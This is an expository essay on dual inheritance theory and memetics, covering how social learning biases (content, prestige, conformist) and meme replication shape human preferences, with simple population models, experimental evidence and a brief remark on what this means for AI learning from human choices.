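# Dual inheritance theory and memetics: how culture and genes shape human preferences, and whose preferences an AI should learn

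## Two inheritance systems and the question of preferences

Dual inheritance theory, also called gene-culture coevolution, explains human behaviour as the result of genetic and cultural evolution acting on each other. People get their genes from their parents and learn many other things from other people, such as a language, a trade, a religion and dietary rules. Dual inheritance theorists count both as inheritance, and they study how each changes over time and affects the other. Both kinds of inheritance have shaped many human preferences.

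The dislike of bitter food is a simple case. Many plants contain poisons, and humans, like other animals, normally take a bitter taste as a sign that a plant is inedible. Yet people will swallow willow bark when they are ill. In *Culture Is Essential*, which opens their 2005 book, Richerson and Boyd explain how that can happen. Some observant healer found that the bark helped, other people learned of it, and the belief spread until a whole population would take something that still tasted foul to them, without any genetic change. Conversely, nearly everybody likes sweet food, but a fast or a taboo can forbid it.

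### Culture, social learning, preferences and values

Heyes notes in *Culture* that the anthropologists Kroeber and Kluckhohn had already identified 164 definitions of "culture" in 1952. Researchers in cultural evolution mostly follow the ecologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who define culture as information that can affect people's behaviour and that they acquire from other members of their species through teaching, imitation and other kinds of social transmission. "Information" here means any mental state, conscious or not, that social learning has produced or modified and that affects behaviour, including skills, beliefs, attitudes and tastes.

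Culture in this sense is information in people's heads, and a group's culture is the total of what its members hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) points out that Richerson and Boyd later allow some cultural information to be stored in artefacts, so their gloss on "information" seems to describe where most of it is rather than define it. The problem is mild for preferences, because a preference is something a person has, whether or not books and tools also store culture.

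Social learning is any learning that other people influence. Its usual opposite is individual learning, in which someone learns directly from the environment, but the two overlap a good deal. For example, a child who tries every food in the kitchen by herself still tries only what the household buys. A cultural variant is one of several alternative beliefs, practices or preferences that people acquire by social learning, such as burying or cremating the dead.

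A preference is a disposition to choose one outcome over another, and a value is a broader standard by which a person judges outcomes. Richerson and Boyd's longest example involves both. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that white Southerners in the United States hold to a code of honour, a value by which a man's reputation is worth defending even at great sacrifice. To see how this value affected choices, they brought students from the North and South into a laboratory in Michigan, where an accomplice bumped into some of them and muttered an insult. Each student then met a very large football player who was walking down the middle of a narrow hall and had been told not to give way. Northerners stepped aside at about six feet whether or not they had been insulted. Southerners stepped aside at nine feet if they had not been insulted and at three feet if they had.

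The experiment is good evidence that an insult brings out a difference between the two groups, but showing that the difference is cultural takes a further argument. Richerson and Boyd dismiss a genetic explanation because the settlers of both regions came mostly from the British Isles and nearby parts of Europe. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since on Nisbett and Cohen's own account Scots-Irish herders settled the South, and English, German and Dutch farmers settled the North. The homicide figures support a cultural explanation better. In the rural and small-town South, killings that arise from quarrels between acquaintances are unusually common, but killings in the course of other crimes are not. We would expect this pattern from a code of honour but not from a general readiness for violence.

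### The three claims

Dual inheritance theorists claim that natural selection on genes produced the human capacity for culture, that culture then began to evolve through social learning, and that it changed the conditions under which selection acts on genes.

The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that the ease of copying, compared with learning for oneself, is not enough to explain why selection would favour a capacity for culture. *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Henrich and McElreath, 2003) sets out his argument. Suppose that a population contains individual learners, who give up some fitness to discover what works, and social learners, who give up less by copying somebody. Call their fitnesses *w*ᵢ and *w*ₛ, and let *p* be the share of social learners. While *p* is small, copiers do very well, because most of the people they copy have learned for themselves what works. As *p* grows,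 copiers increasingly copy other copiers, their behaviour lags behind a changing environment, and *w*ₛ falls. The population settles where *w*ₛ = *w*ᵢ. Average fitness there is *p* *w*ₛ + (1 − *p*) *w*ᵢ, which equals *w*ᵢ, so the population is no better off than one with no copiers.

So the ease of social learning cannot alone explain how one tropical primate came to live everywhere from the Arctic to the Australian desert. Boyd and Richerson found that social learning does raise average fitness if it makes individual learning more efficient, or if it lets behaviour accumulate beyond what one person could learn in a lifetime. Henrich and McElreath think that accumulation matters far more, and they illustrate it with Robert Burke's 1860 expedition across Australia. Burke and his companions ran out of supplies on the way back and came to live on bread from nardoo, a fern they had seen Aboriginal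 people eat. They did not know that nardoo is toxic unless properly processed. Burke and his companion Wills died; a third man, King, survived because the Yantruwanta took him in. The explorers were intelligent and well equipped, and had been in the desert for months, but they lacked a technique that generations of other people had developed.

The models also suggest when natural selection should favor a capacity for culture. If the environment changes only over thousands of generations, genes can adapt without the burden of a brain that learns from others. If it changes every generation, what older people know is no longer useful. Social learning does best when the environment changes over tens or hundreds of generations. Henrich and McElreath connect this with ice-core data, in which the climate becomes more variable over the same fourteen million years in which several lines of mammals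 evolved larger brains for their body size. The fact that both increased together is weak evidence that one caused the other, though relative brain size does correlate with social learning across primate species. The usefulness of culture also makes it puzzling that cumulative culture is so rare. Boyd and Richerson's answer is that accurate imitation takes a lot of resources to develop, and that while few animals have it there is little accumulated knowledge to imitate. The capacity is therefore hard to establish, but easy to maintain once it is common. Nobody has a good account of how human ancestors overcame the initial difficulty, as Henrich and McElreath more or less admit.

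The claim that culture evolves in its own right relies on what biologists call population thinking, which explains a population by tracking the variants its members carry. Some moral ideas are more appealing than others, some skills are easier to learn accurately, and some beliefs make their holders more likely to survive or become prominent, and so to be imitated. Over many generations, these differences change what a population believes and wants.

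Many evolutionary social scientists accept all of this and still deny that it makes a fundamental difference. They treat culture as one more environmental influence, to which minds respond in ways shaped by genetic selection. In their view, when people now do things that lower their reproduction, an old psychology is misfiring in new surroundings. Richerson and Boyd answer that culture is also an ultimate cause of behaviour, on a par with selection on genes. Beliefs that bring prestige and money in modern societies may reduce the number of children people have, yet they spread because people imitate the prestigious. The habit of imitating prestigious people may itself have evolved genetically, so this example does not quite settle the matter. But the habit does not explain which beliefs prestigious people will hold. Explaining that requires the history of the beliefs, and on this point the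 dual inheritance theorists seem to have the stronger argument.

Culture also affects genetic evolution, because it is a large part of the environment in which people survive and have children. The best-known case is dairying, which favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood. Richerson and Boyd conjecture that something similar could have happened to human temperament in the distant past. Cooperative norms may have put people who were too belligerent to follow them at a disadvantage. This would have selected for genes that made people more docile, which would have allowed still more demanding norms.

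Boyd and Richerson illustrated the general case with a diagram in the journal *Zygon*. A person's genotype and "culturetype" together determine behaviour, which determines two separate fitnesses, one genetic and one cultural. For each genotype, some culturetype has the highest cultural fitness, and plotting these pairs gives one line. Plotting the genotype with the highest genetic fitness for each culturetype gives another. The two lines need not coincide, so the behaviour that spreads best by learning need not be the behaviour that leaves the most descendants.

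### How the two systems differ

In vertical transmission people learn from their parents, in oblique transmission from other members of the older generation, such as teachers, and in horizontal transmission from their peers. Ram, Liberman and Feldman (2019) trace the models of these routes to *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, 1981), which drew on the theory of epidemics. A belief can pass from person to person by any of these routes, much as an infection can. Human genes pass only vertically, but the chapter *Vertical and horizontal transmission* points out that plants and bacteria commonly pass genes horizontally as well.

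| | Genes (in humans) | Culture |
|---|---|---|
| Number of "parents" | Two | Any number, and it can differ from one variant to the next |
| Direction | Vertical | Vertical, oblique and horizontal |
| Timing | All at once, at fertilisation | Over a lifetime, so that earlier learning affects later learning |
| Copying accuracy | Very high | Variable; learners often misremember or reconstruct |
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination, which do not aim at any benefit | Errors, but also individual learning and deliberate invention |
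| Recipient's choice | None | Some: people can adopt, alter or drop a variant |

Mesoudi (2024) reports in *Cultural Evolution* that, in the early models, horizontal transmission changes a population faster than vertical transmission does. In Stanford News' *Q&A with Stanford’s Marcus Feldman on the extension of biology through culture*, Feldman called learning from parents very conservative and gave religious attitudes and political preferences as examples. He also described two preferences about family life that changed at very different speeds in the same population. The number of children that most people wanted fell to two or fewer in perhaps one generation. The wish for a son, which was tied to carrying on the family name and to who may perform burial rites, hardly changed, and the result was an extreme sex ratio.

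The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher William Wimsatt's argument that the number of cultural parents can vary even for a single belief. One person may come to believe in God through a single evangelist, another through both parents, and a third through years among believers. Wimsatt saw this as a formidable obstacle to borrowing geneticists' models, because culture lacks the fixed rules of inheritance that geneticists can rely on. Dual inheritance theorists reply, in effect, by building several parents and frequent errors into their models from the start.

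The last row of the table also needs some caution. Richerson and Boyd (2005) argue in *Not By Genes Alone* that humans are unusually active in their own evolution because "we each choose which cultural variants to adopt and which to neglect". But their definition of culture includes mental states that people are not conscious of, and a small child hardly chooses her first language or her first idea of what is disgusting. Even adults who set out to change a culture tend to have modest effects. Richerson and Boyd give the example of Gandhi, who could not persuade Hindus to reform the caste system.

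### From Darwin to 1985

Before Darwin proposed natural selection, linguists held that languages branch and diversify as species do. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin took up the philologist Max Müller's idea that words and grammatical forms struggle for life and that the shorter, easier ones win. He insisted that this was literally natural selection. He also believed that animals pass on habits they acquire during life, which is mistaken as biology but a fair description of how culture is transmitted.

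Evolutionary thinking then lost its standing in the social sciences. Mesoudi blames its association with eugenics and the false belief that evolution means progress through fixed stages. Like many of his colleagues, the anthropologist A. L. Kroeber argued that cultural facts should be explained chiefly by other cultural facts. The psychologist Donald Campbell returned to the subject in the 1960s. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins, in *The Selfish Gene*, proposed the meme, a unit of culture that spreads by being copied from person to person. Charles Lumsden and E. O. Wilson coined a rival word, "culturgen", in 1980, and a year later built a mathematical theory of genes and mind around it in *Genes, Mind, and Culture*. Many reviewers were scathing, and "meme" displaced "culturgen".

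The work that lasted began with transmission and left open whether culture comes in units at all. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman worked out the mathematics of the three routes of transmission in 1981. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson (1985) used the methods of population biology to study how genetic and cultural evolution interact, and set out the "dual inheritance model" in their first chapter. The framework was stronger on theory than on measurement. Twenty years later, Richerson and Boyd wrote that the relative strength of the different forces in real cases was still hardly known.

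When an AI is trained on human choices, the origin of a preference affects how far it will generalise to other people. Two people who refuse the same dish look identical in the data, though one may find it bitter and the other may belong to a community that forbids it. The dislike of bitterness would probably appear in almost any population, but the taboo may not exist outside the community, and its members' children may drop it.

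## How learning from others changes what a population believes and wants

Suppose a share *p* of a community keeps a food taboo. To predict whether the taboo will spread, dual inheritance theorists write down how each learner decides what to copy, then calculate the share *p*′ that will keep it after one round of learning. A round may be a generation, if children learn from adults, or a week, if friends learn from each other. The same calculation works for beliefs, techniques and preferences.

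In the simplest case, called unbiased copying, each learner picks one person at random and copies them. *Model 5*, a chapter of Alex Mesoudi's online modelling tutorial, gives the example of a variant that 70% of people hold, which each learner then adopts with a probability of 0.7. In a large population, the share of people who hold the variant therefore stays the same (*p*′ = *p*), however much they learn from one another. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015) treat unbiased copying as the null model in their handbook chapter *Cultural Evolution*. The share changes only if people make mistakes, happen to meet unusual examples, find things out for themselves, or favour some variants or some people over others.

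### Error and drift

Learners sometimes misunderstand what they see. If a share *p* of people hold a variant and a share *e* of learners mistakenly adopt the opposite one, the variant's share after one round of learning is *p*′ = *p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*). With *e* = 0.05, a variant that 90% of people hold falls to 86% in one round. Errors that are equally likely in either direction push every popular variant back towards 50%, although learners who follow the majority partly offset this effect.

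Chance changes how common a variant is even if copying is perfect. When *N* learners each copy someone at random, the variant's new share typically differs from its old share, *p*, by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For a variant at 50%, that is ten percentage points in a village of 25 people and one point in a town of 2,500. This random change is called cultural drift. Nothing pulls the share back once it has moved, so it keeps drifting until one variant disappears, which happens soonest in small communities. Hahn and Bentley found that drift approximates the changing popularity of American baby names reasonably well. Parents do have reasons for the names they choose, but those reasons may differ so much that they cancel out across the country, so we can learn little from the fit about how any one family decided.

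### Individual improvement and attractive content

A cook learns a recipe, improves it, and teaches the improved version. Boyd and Richerson call this guided variation, in which individual learning directs the change and social learning preserves it. If a share *g* of the people without the improvement discover it in each round, and everyone passes on what they have, then the share of people with the improvement goes from *p* to *p*′ = *p* + *g*(1 − *p*).

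A content bias is a tendency to adopt a variant because of what it is, as when people prefer steel axes to stone ones because they fell trees with less work. Suppose that each learner observes two people. If the two agree, the learner copies them. If they disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), the learner takes the more attractive variant with probability (1 + *B*)/2 instead of one half. Adding the two cases gives *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + *B*), which simplifies to

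*p*′ = *p* + *Bp*(1 − *p*).

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) makes this force behave differently from guided variation. Learners can choose the attractive variant over the other only if they meet both, and they seldom meet both when the attractive variant is very rare or almost universal. The table shows how a variant spreads when 1% of the population has it at the start.

| Round | Content bias, *B* = 0.2 | Guided variation, *g* = 0.05 |
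|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 6% | 41% |
| 20 | 29% | 65% |
| 30 | 75% | 79% |
| 40 | 96% | 87% |
| 50 | over 99% | 92% |

Under a content bias, the variant spreads slowly, then fast, then slowly again, which gives an S-shaped curve. Under guided variation, it spreads fastest at the start, when most people have yet to discover it. Henrich and McElreath report that Henrich used such differences to interpret the recorded spread of innovations, and concluded that biased copying had played a strong role and individual learning had not. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an S-shaped curve can also appear without any copying, for instance if the price of a new tool falls steadily and people buy it as soon as they can afford it.

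Some content biases probably have a genetic basis. Children in several societies remember particularly well that an animal is dangerous, and when they make mistakes, they tend to judge harmless animals to be dangerous. Other content biases come from culture, because accepting one idea makes a person more likely to accept another that fits it.

*Enhanced “Green Nudging”* applies a bias of this sort to consumer preferences. In each period, everyone with a "green" preference has a chance γ of switching to a preference for the conventional product, which may be cheaper, more pleasant or better suited to existing habits. The green share, *p*, therefore loses γ*p* per period, and γ does not depend on how many people already favour the conventional product. The paper calls this a direct bias, Boyd and Richerson's term for content bias, but it works more like guided variation because people drop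 the green preference through their own experience, whether or not they meet anyone who has already dropped it.

### Why natural selection would favour copying

Alan Rogers argued that copiers alone do not raise a population's average fitness. Suppose the right behaviour adds 10 units of fitness, discovering it for oneself takes away 4, and the environment changes once in ten generations on average, after which the old behaviour is worth nothing. Individual learners always get 6. A single copier among them averages 9, because the copied behaviour is still right nine times out of ten. When half the population copies, a copier's average falls to about 8.2, and when five people in six copy, it falls to 6, the same as an individual learner's.

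Boyd and Richerson tried to avoid this result by letting copiers recognise individual learners and prefer to learn from them. They also added copying errors, more than two behaviours and an environment that varies from place to place. None of these changes made the population fitter, but copying selectively does, because it makes individual learning more efficient. If everyone in the example above copies first and learns for themselves only when the copied behaviour fails, they lose nothing nine times out of ten and lose 4 once in ten, so the average is 9.6 instead of 6.

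This assumes that people can tell without effort or risk whether a behaviour works. They often cannot do so for diets, medicines or ways of raising children, so they need indirect clues, such as who is doing well and what most people do.

### Copying the successful, the prestigious and the similar

A young hunter who wants to know how long to make his arrows can look at the three best hunters and average the lengths of their arrows. Chudek and colleagues use this example to show how a population can improve a technique that nobody understands. If there is a best length and everyone learns this way, arrow lengths will converge on it under many conditions, even if nobody has a theory of aerodynamics.

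Suppose the holders of one of two variants do better than the holders of the other by an amount *d*, and learners respond to the difference with strength β. Then *p*′ = *p* + β*dp*(1 − *p*). This is the same equation as for a content bias, but the advantage now comes from how well the variant's holders do, not from the variant's own appeal. The resulting dynamic is usually mathematically the same as natural selection on genes.

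Success is an unreliable clue, however. A hunter may have had a lucky month, and even if his success is real, it may come from his arrows, his hunting grounds or his prayers. Learners who cannot tell which of these matters may do best to copy them all. Henrich and McElreath point out that selection can favour this wholesale copying even though it spreads useless and harmful habits along with useful ones.

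Prestige is an even less direct sign of skill. People defer to those they want to learn from, so a newcomer who cannot judge skill can watch whom others defer to. This saves effort, but the newcomer then depends on the judgement of people who may have chosen whom to defer to in the same way.

There is a good deal of experimental evidence that people copy selectively. Young children would rather learn the names and uses of objects from a skilled stranger than from a less skilled teacher they know, and this preference lasts at least a week. Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi asked adults to design a virtual arrowhead for hunting. Participants preferred to copy designers whose arrowheads had earned more and designers who had received attention from others, particularly when the participants were struggling with the task.

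*Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, a recent paper, combines an experiment with a model of genetic evolution. In the model, prestige-biased copying evolves under a wide range of conditions. In the experiment, prestige was a reliable sign of skill except when participants had very poor information about payoffs. The relationship was much weaker in that case, and several people with little skill gained considerable prestige. This matters for preferences because it is often unclear what the payoff of a taste or an ideal would be.

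*Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers* (Niitsuma, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 55 million posts and 520 million reposts on Twitter. It reports that influential users extend the reach of other people's posts more effectively than ordinary users do, and attributes this to prestige bias, a preference for copying prestigious people. In data like these, it is hard to separate that preference from the effect of more people seeing what influential users repost.

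Learners also favour people who resemble them. Infants of 14 to 18 months remember an action better if a three-year-old performs it than if an adult does, and children prefer to learn from people of their own sex and people with a familiar accent. This bias divides a population into groups that learn mostly among themselves and can then come to differ, even if it favours no particular variant. Researchers in the United States, Germany and Japan have found that suicides rise after well-publicised suicides of famous people, an example of both prestige and similarity bias. Those who die tend to match the famous person in sex and ethnicity. The rise is not followed by a matching fall, so many of these people would probably not have killed themselves otherwise.

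Copying can alter what people want as well as what they do. Humans are born with an aversion to chilli, yet whole cuisines depend on it. Billing and Sherman surveyed recipes from around the world and found more antimicrobial spices in those from places where food spoils more dangerously. Chudek and colleagues suggest that people learned their tastes from slightly healthier neighbours over many generations. The correlation between spices and spoilage is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because neighbouring societies share recipes as well as climates. But Chudek and colleagues also cite neuroscientific work in which seeing others prefer something made people enjoy or desire it more, even when they were alone.

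It is unclear how fixed these biases are. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* reports six experiments in which 1,941 participants repeatedly chose between coloured options for uncertain rewards while seeing other people's choices or payoffs. The rewards participants had received themselves shaped how they used this social information. If that holds outside the laboratory, *B* and β depend partly on experience, and people who grow up where prestigious people are poor guides may learn to ignore them.

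### Following the majority

Conformist bias here means adopting the majority variant at a rate higher than its share of the population. Unbiased copiers also tend to adopt the majority variant, but only in proportion to its share, so if 60% of people hold it, 60% of learners adopt it. Among conformists, more than 60% adopt it, so the majority grows.

To model this, let each learner observe three people. With probability *D* the learner adopts whatever at least two of them do, and otherwise copies one of them at random. The chance that at least two of the three hold the variant is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so *p*′ = (1 − *D*)*p* + *D*(3*p*² − 2*p*³), or

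*p*′ = *p* + *Dp*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

The last factor is positive above one half and negative below it. With *D* = 0.3, a group at 0.60 moves to 0.614 and a group at 0.40 moves to 0.386. After ten rounds they are at about 0.83 and 0.17, and after twenty at 0.99 and 0.01. Two groups that began with a modest difference, perhaps through drift, end up with opposite customs, although neither custom is better or more attractive. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* extends the three-person case to any number of variants. The variant that is most common at the start takes over, even if far less than half the population has it then.

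Migration can undo this. If the two groups are equally large and a share *m* of each moves to the other after every round, then for *D* = 0.3 the groups can remain different only if *m* is below about 4.5%. Above that, the slightest imbalance lets one variant take over both groups.

Following the majority can be a sensible way to learn. Henrich and McElreath imagine hunters who each have a 60% chance of noticing that blowguns bring in slightly more than bows. A hunter who looks at ten others and does what most of them do raises his chance of choosing the blowgun to about 75%. But if each hunter were more likely to be wrong than right, copying the majority would make him wrong even more often. Conformity strengthens whatever tendency individuals already have, and it can't lead to new discoveries if everyone relies on it alone.

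In simulations by Henrich and Boyd, selection favoured a substantial conformist bias under a wider range of conditions than it favoured learning from parents. Eriksson, Enquist and Ghirlanda's theoretical work found that selection favoured it under a much narrower range of conditions. The models therefore do not settle how conformist we should expect people to be, and researchers now study the question largely through experiments.

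### How conformist people are

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line. Subjects erred less than 1% of the time when alone, but when actors unanimously gave the same wrong answer, subjects agreed with them more than a third of the time. This is strong evidence of social influence, but it does not settle whether people copy majorities disproportionately. A third is far less than the share of the group that had already given the wrong answer, so the result does not show disproportionate copying. It does not rule it out either, because subjects could see the lines for themselves and had to weigh what they saw against what the group said.

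Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007), in *Conformists and Mavericks*, removed this difficulty by separating people who learned for themselves from people who could only copy. Seventy students in Zürich repeatedly chose between a red and a blue "technology", one of which paid about 38 points on average and the other about 30. Thirty students, the individual learners, saw their own earnings after each choice. The other forty saw only how many in a group of five individual learners had chosen each colour.

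Of the forty, 28 said afterwards that they had tended to follow the majority, and their choices were consistent with this. Their estimated *D* was 0.38, so a learner who saw three of the five choose red would choose red with a probability of 0.75. The other twelve, the mavericks, largely ignored what they saw. The strongest conformists earned the most, because the individual learners were discovering the better colour.

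If the mavericks chose each colour half the time, the forty learners together would choose red 68% of the time after seeing three reds out of five, and 76% after seeing four. A population of such learners would enlarge a narrow majority but shrink a large one, so it would never become uniform. The experiment also cannot show whether people conformed because it benefited them or because they like to match others, since conforming was never a disadvantage on average.

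Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, argued that experiments with only two options underestimate conformity. If half of people wear the same colour of shirt, that colour is no more popular than chance would make it when there are two colours, but five times as popular when there are ten. In groups of 5 to 11, 74 participants with usable data saw between two and six lines for three seconds and were asked which was longest. They then saw what the others had actually chosen and answered again for money. Participants changed a little over 10% of their answers when there were two lines and almost 30% when there were six. The researchers classified 97% of participants as conformist to some degree. In a second experiment, which used two lines and mixed some random answers in with the real ones, they classified 91% as conformist,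 or 85% without an adjustment for the random answers.

These percentages probably overstate the case. With two lines, a participant who saw 80% of the others choose a line had only a 59% chance of switching to it. A conformist bias in the strict sense requires a chance above 80%. Muthukrishna and colleagues attribute the shortfall to participants' own first impressions, which is plausible but raises the same problem as Asch's experiment. They also classified individuals by how steeply their response rose with the number of others who chose a line, and assumed that the rise was centred on the share expected by chance. In the pooled data, it was centred well above that share. The result for six lines is more convincing, because a participant who saw 80% of the others agree was almost certain to follow.

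Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, looked for conformist bias in a more ordinary setting. Visitors to Edinburgh Zoo could answer questions about the research centre on a card, by writing or drawing. The researchers displayed sixteen earlier answers above the desk and varied the share that were written from 0 to 100% in steps of 25. Across 35 sessions and 738 analysed cards, the share of written answers rose from 38% when visitors saw only drawings to about 93% when they saw only writing. The rise was close to a straight line, and its slight curvature was the opposite of what a conformist bias would produce.

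Two other studies found no conformist bias, but Muthukrishna and colleagues reply that these offered no reward for doing well and had no right answer. This applies only partly to the zoo study, where there was a prize but visitors did not know what would win it. Many preferences also have no right answer, so if conformist bias appears only where there is one, it will explain people's techniques better than their preferences. Claidière and colleagues suggest studying cases where people conform to gain approval or avoid punishment, which would include many moral and religious preferences.

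Observing whole populations does not solve the problem. Eriksson, Cownden and Strimling (2017), in *Social learning may lead to population level conformity*, modelled learners who observe one person at a time and so cannot know what the majority does. Each observation changes the learner's probability of using a behaviour. Depending on the rule for that change, the population can still move towards the majority behaviour or away from it. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends checking whether learners copy certain individuals, such as elders or experts, more than others. The paper also expresses doubt that there is strong support for conformist transmission at all. More recently, *The illusion of conformity* has raised the possibility that independent learning can mimic social influence.

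Studies that track individuals avoid some of these objections. *Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food* estimates a conformity parameter that equals 1 for unbiased copying. It averaged 1.67 for young females and 1.95 for young males, but 1.14 for adult females and 0.89 for adult males. The probability that the true value exceeds 1 was 0.86 for young females and 0.92 for young males, so the evidence is only suggestive. We shouldn't assume from parrots that humans follow the same pattern, but if they did, majorities would matter most while people are forming their first preferences.

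A population can become fairly uniform without conformist bias. Visitors to the zoo slightly preferred writing, and Claidière and colleagues calculate that if the first session had displayed only drawings and each later session a random selection of the previous session's cards, writing would have risen to roughly 80%. But every zoo with similar visitors would have reached the same level. Unbiased copying of an attractive variant can therefore explain why people within a group agree, but not why neighbouring groups continue to disagree, as the Old Order Amish and other Americans do about electricity. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors, is predicted to sustain cultural variation* predicts that such differences last because groups reinforce their norms.

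## Memes as units that copy themselves

Dual inheritance theorists count how many people hold a cultural variant, and their equations work whether or not the variant is a distinct thing that people copy. Memetics, the study of memes, makes the stronger claim that culture consists of such things and that natural selection acts on them in their own right. The theory began as a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (Dawkins, 1976). Dawkins complained that other Darwinians looked for a biological advantage in every custom, for instance by explaining tribal religion as a way of holding hunting bands together. He found such explanations plausible but thought they could not account for the immense differences between cultures.

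Richard Dawkins argued that genes matter in evolution because they are replicators, entities that make faithful copies of themselves. He was prepared to bet that all life everywhere evolves through the differential survival of replicators of some kind. He counted tunes, catch-phrases, fashions, scientific ideas and ways of making pots as replicators too, because they pass from brain to brain by imitation. Since people do the copying, the psychologist Susan Blackmore suggests in *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose* that "replicatee" might be a better word.

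### Longevity, fecundity and fidelity

Dawkins expected successful memes to have the same three qualities as successful genes. Longevity is how long copies last, fecundity is how many further copies they produce, and copying fidelity is how closely each new copy matches the old one. He thought the lifetime of any single copy hardly mattered. The "Auld Lang Syne" in his head would die with him, but other people would sing it for centuries. Fecundity matters much more, and he proposed to measure it by counting citations of a scientific idea, people whistling a tune, or sales of a style of shoe. Some memes, such as stiletto heels, spread quickly and do not last, while Jewish religious law has lasted for thousands of years, which Dawkins attributed to the permanence of written records.

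Dawkins admitted to being "on shaky ground" about whether memes are copied faithfully. Much of his book came from the biologist Robert Trivers, but he had changed the emphasis of Trivers's ideas and mixed them with his own and other people's. Genes do not blend like this, but Dawkins pointed out that their effects can seem to. The child of a black and a white parent has skin of an intermediate colour, although the child inherits each of the many genes involved whole. Ideas that seem to blend might likewise consist of many small memes. This argument shows only that discrete memes are possible. Memeticists have no experiment comparable to Mendel's crosses of pea plants, which gave biologists positive evidence of discrete genes because traits that had vanished in one generation reappeared intact in the next.

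### Memes that spread without helping anyone

In *Gene and Meme*, Blackmore relates that the philosopher Daniel Dennett asks who benefits ("Cui bono?") from any evolved trait. Biologists usually answer that the organism or its genes do. Dawkins added that a cultural trait may have evolved "simply because it is advantageous to itself". He called such memes selfish as a figure of speech, since memes have no desires. The memes we see are the ones whose effects led people to copy them.

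Dawkins's clearest example comes from the notes he added in 1989. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", yet nearly everybody sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggests that the *s* and *k* of "sake" carry across a noisy room, so a child who does not know the words picks up the wrong version even when nineteen people out of twenty are singing the right one. On his account, the new words spread because they are easier to hear, even though nobody prefers them or gains anything by singing them.

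Celibacy is a more serious example, because it involves one of the strongest human preferences. A gene that made people celibate would soon disappear. But suppose a celibate priest, with no family to look after, persuades two boys to become celibate priests, while a married priest persuades only one to become a married priest. The number of celibate priests then doubles every generation, although none of them has children. This can happen only because priests teach other people's sons, since celibacy would die out if it passed only from parent to child.

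Dawkins assumed for the sake of argument that marriage weakens a priest's influence. A church could equally have imposed celibacy to stop priests from leaving its property to their sons, and the rule would then have spread because it served an institution that could enforce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fracchia and Lewontin object that evolutionary accounts of culture leave out this kind of social power. Dawkins's example shows that culture can favour a preference that prevents reproduction, but not that celibacy spread as he described.

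Some of Dawkins's colleagues objected that a belief spreads because it appeals to human brains, and that genes built those brains. Dawkins agreed, but answered that once brains can imitate, the ideas that spread no longer need to serve the genes. Blackmore goes further, arguing that being useful to people is only one way a meme can succeed. In *Memetics does provide a useful way*, she writes that this separates memetics from its rivals, most of which treat genes as the final arbiter. That is hardly fair to dual inheritance theorists, who have long argued that imitating prestigious people can lead to smaller families. Chvaja (2020) describes the difference more accurately in *Why Did Memetics Fail?*, arguing that both theories allow for harmful culture, but that memeticists made it their central claim without enough evidence.

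Dawkins also expected memes to form mutually supporting groups, which later writers called memeplexes. He thought an organised church might combine doctrines, rituals, laws and music that help one another survive, much as a carnivore's teeth, claws and guts suit one another. The threat of hell gives people a reason to obey the priest, and praise for faith without evidence discourages them from questioning whether hell exists. Such a combination can arise without any priest planning it. A new idea has to compete among people who already hold the established ones, so an established set can be hard to displace.

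### A model of two competing memes

Suppose that each holder of variant *i* passes it on to *w*ᵢ learners on average, and that these learners make up the population in the next round. If *x*ᵢ is the variant's share of the population, its new share is

*x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is the average copying rate across the whole population. This is the discrete replicator equation. A variant grows if its copying rate is above average and shrinks if it is below.

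Suppose five of 100 singers sing "the sake of" and each teaches that version to three children, while each of the other 95 teaches the original to two. In the next round, 15 children sing "the sake of" and 190 sing the original, so the new version's share rises from 5% to 15/205, or about 7%. Applying the same rates repeatedly gives the following shares.

| Round | Share who sing "the sake of" |
|---|---|
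| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 15 | 96% |
| 20 | over 99% |

The table depends only on the ratio of the copying rates. Rates of 0.9 and 0.6 would give the same table, although fewer people would sing the song in each round.

If there are two variants, A and B, and *p* is the share of A, the equation becomes *p*′ = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(*w*ₐ − *w*ᵦ)/*w̄*. Apart from the division by *w̄*, this is the equation for a content bias. A variant's spread along this S-shaped curve is not evidence for memetics in particular, because a dual inheritance theorist would predict nearly the same curve.

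Fidelity also matters in the model. Suppose that some of the children who learn "the sake of" later read Burns and go back to his words. If one in ten does so, the new version settles at 70% instead of taking over. If one in five does, it settles at 40%. If one in three does, it disappears, because losing a third of its copies cancels its advantage of three copies to two.

### Comparison with an epidemic

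In the replicator equation everybody holds one variant or another. That suits two versions of a song, but many people have simply never heard a given rumour. An epidemic model divides the population into those who have caught something and those who have not. If a share *i* believes the rumour, then

*i*′ = *i* + β*i*(1 − *i*) − γ*i*.

Here β measures how readily believers persuade the people they meet, and γ is the share of believers who forget or reject the rumour in each round. While the rumour is rare, each believer persuades about β/γ people before dropping it, so it spreads only if β/γ is greater than one. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, the share of believers grows to a third of the population and levels off.

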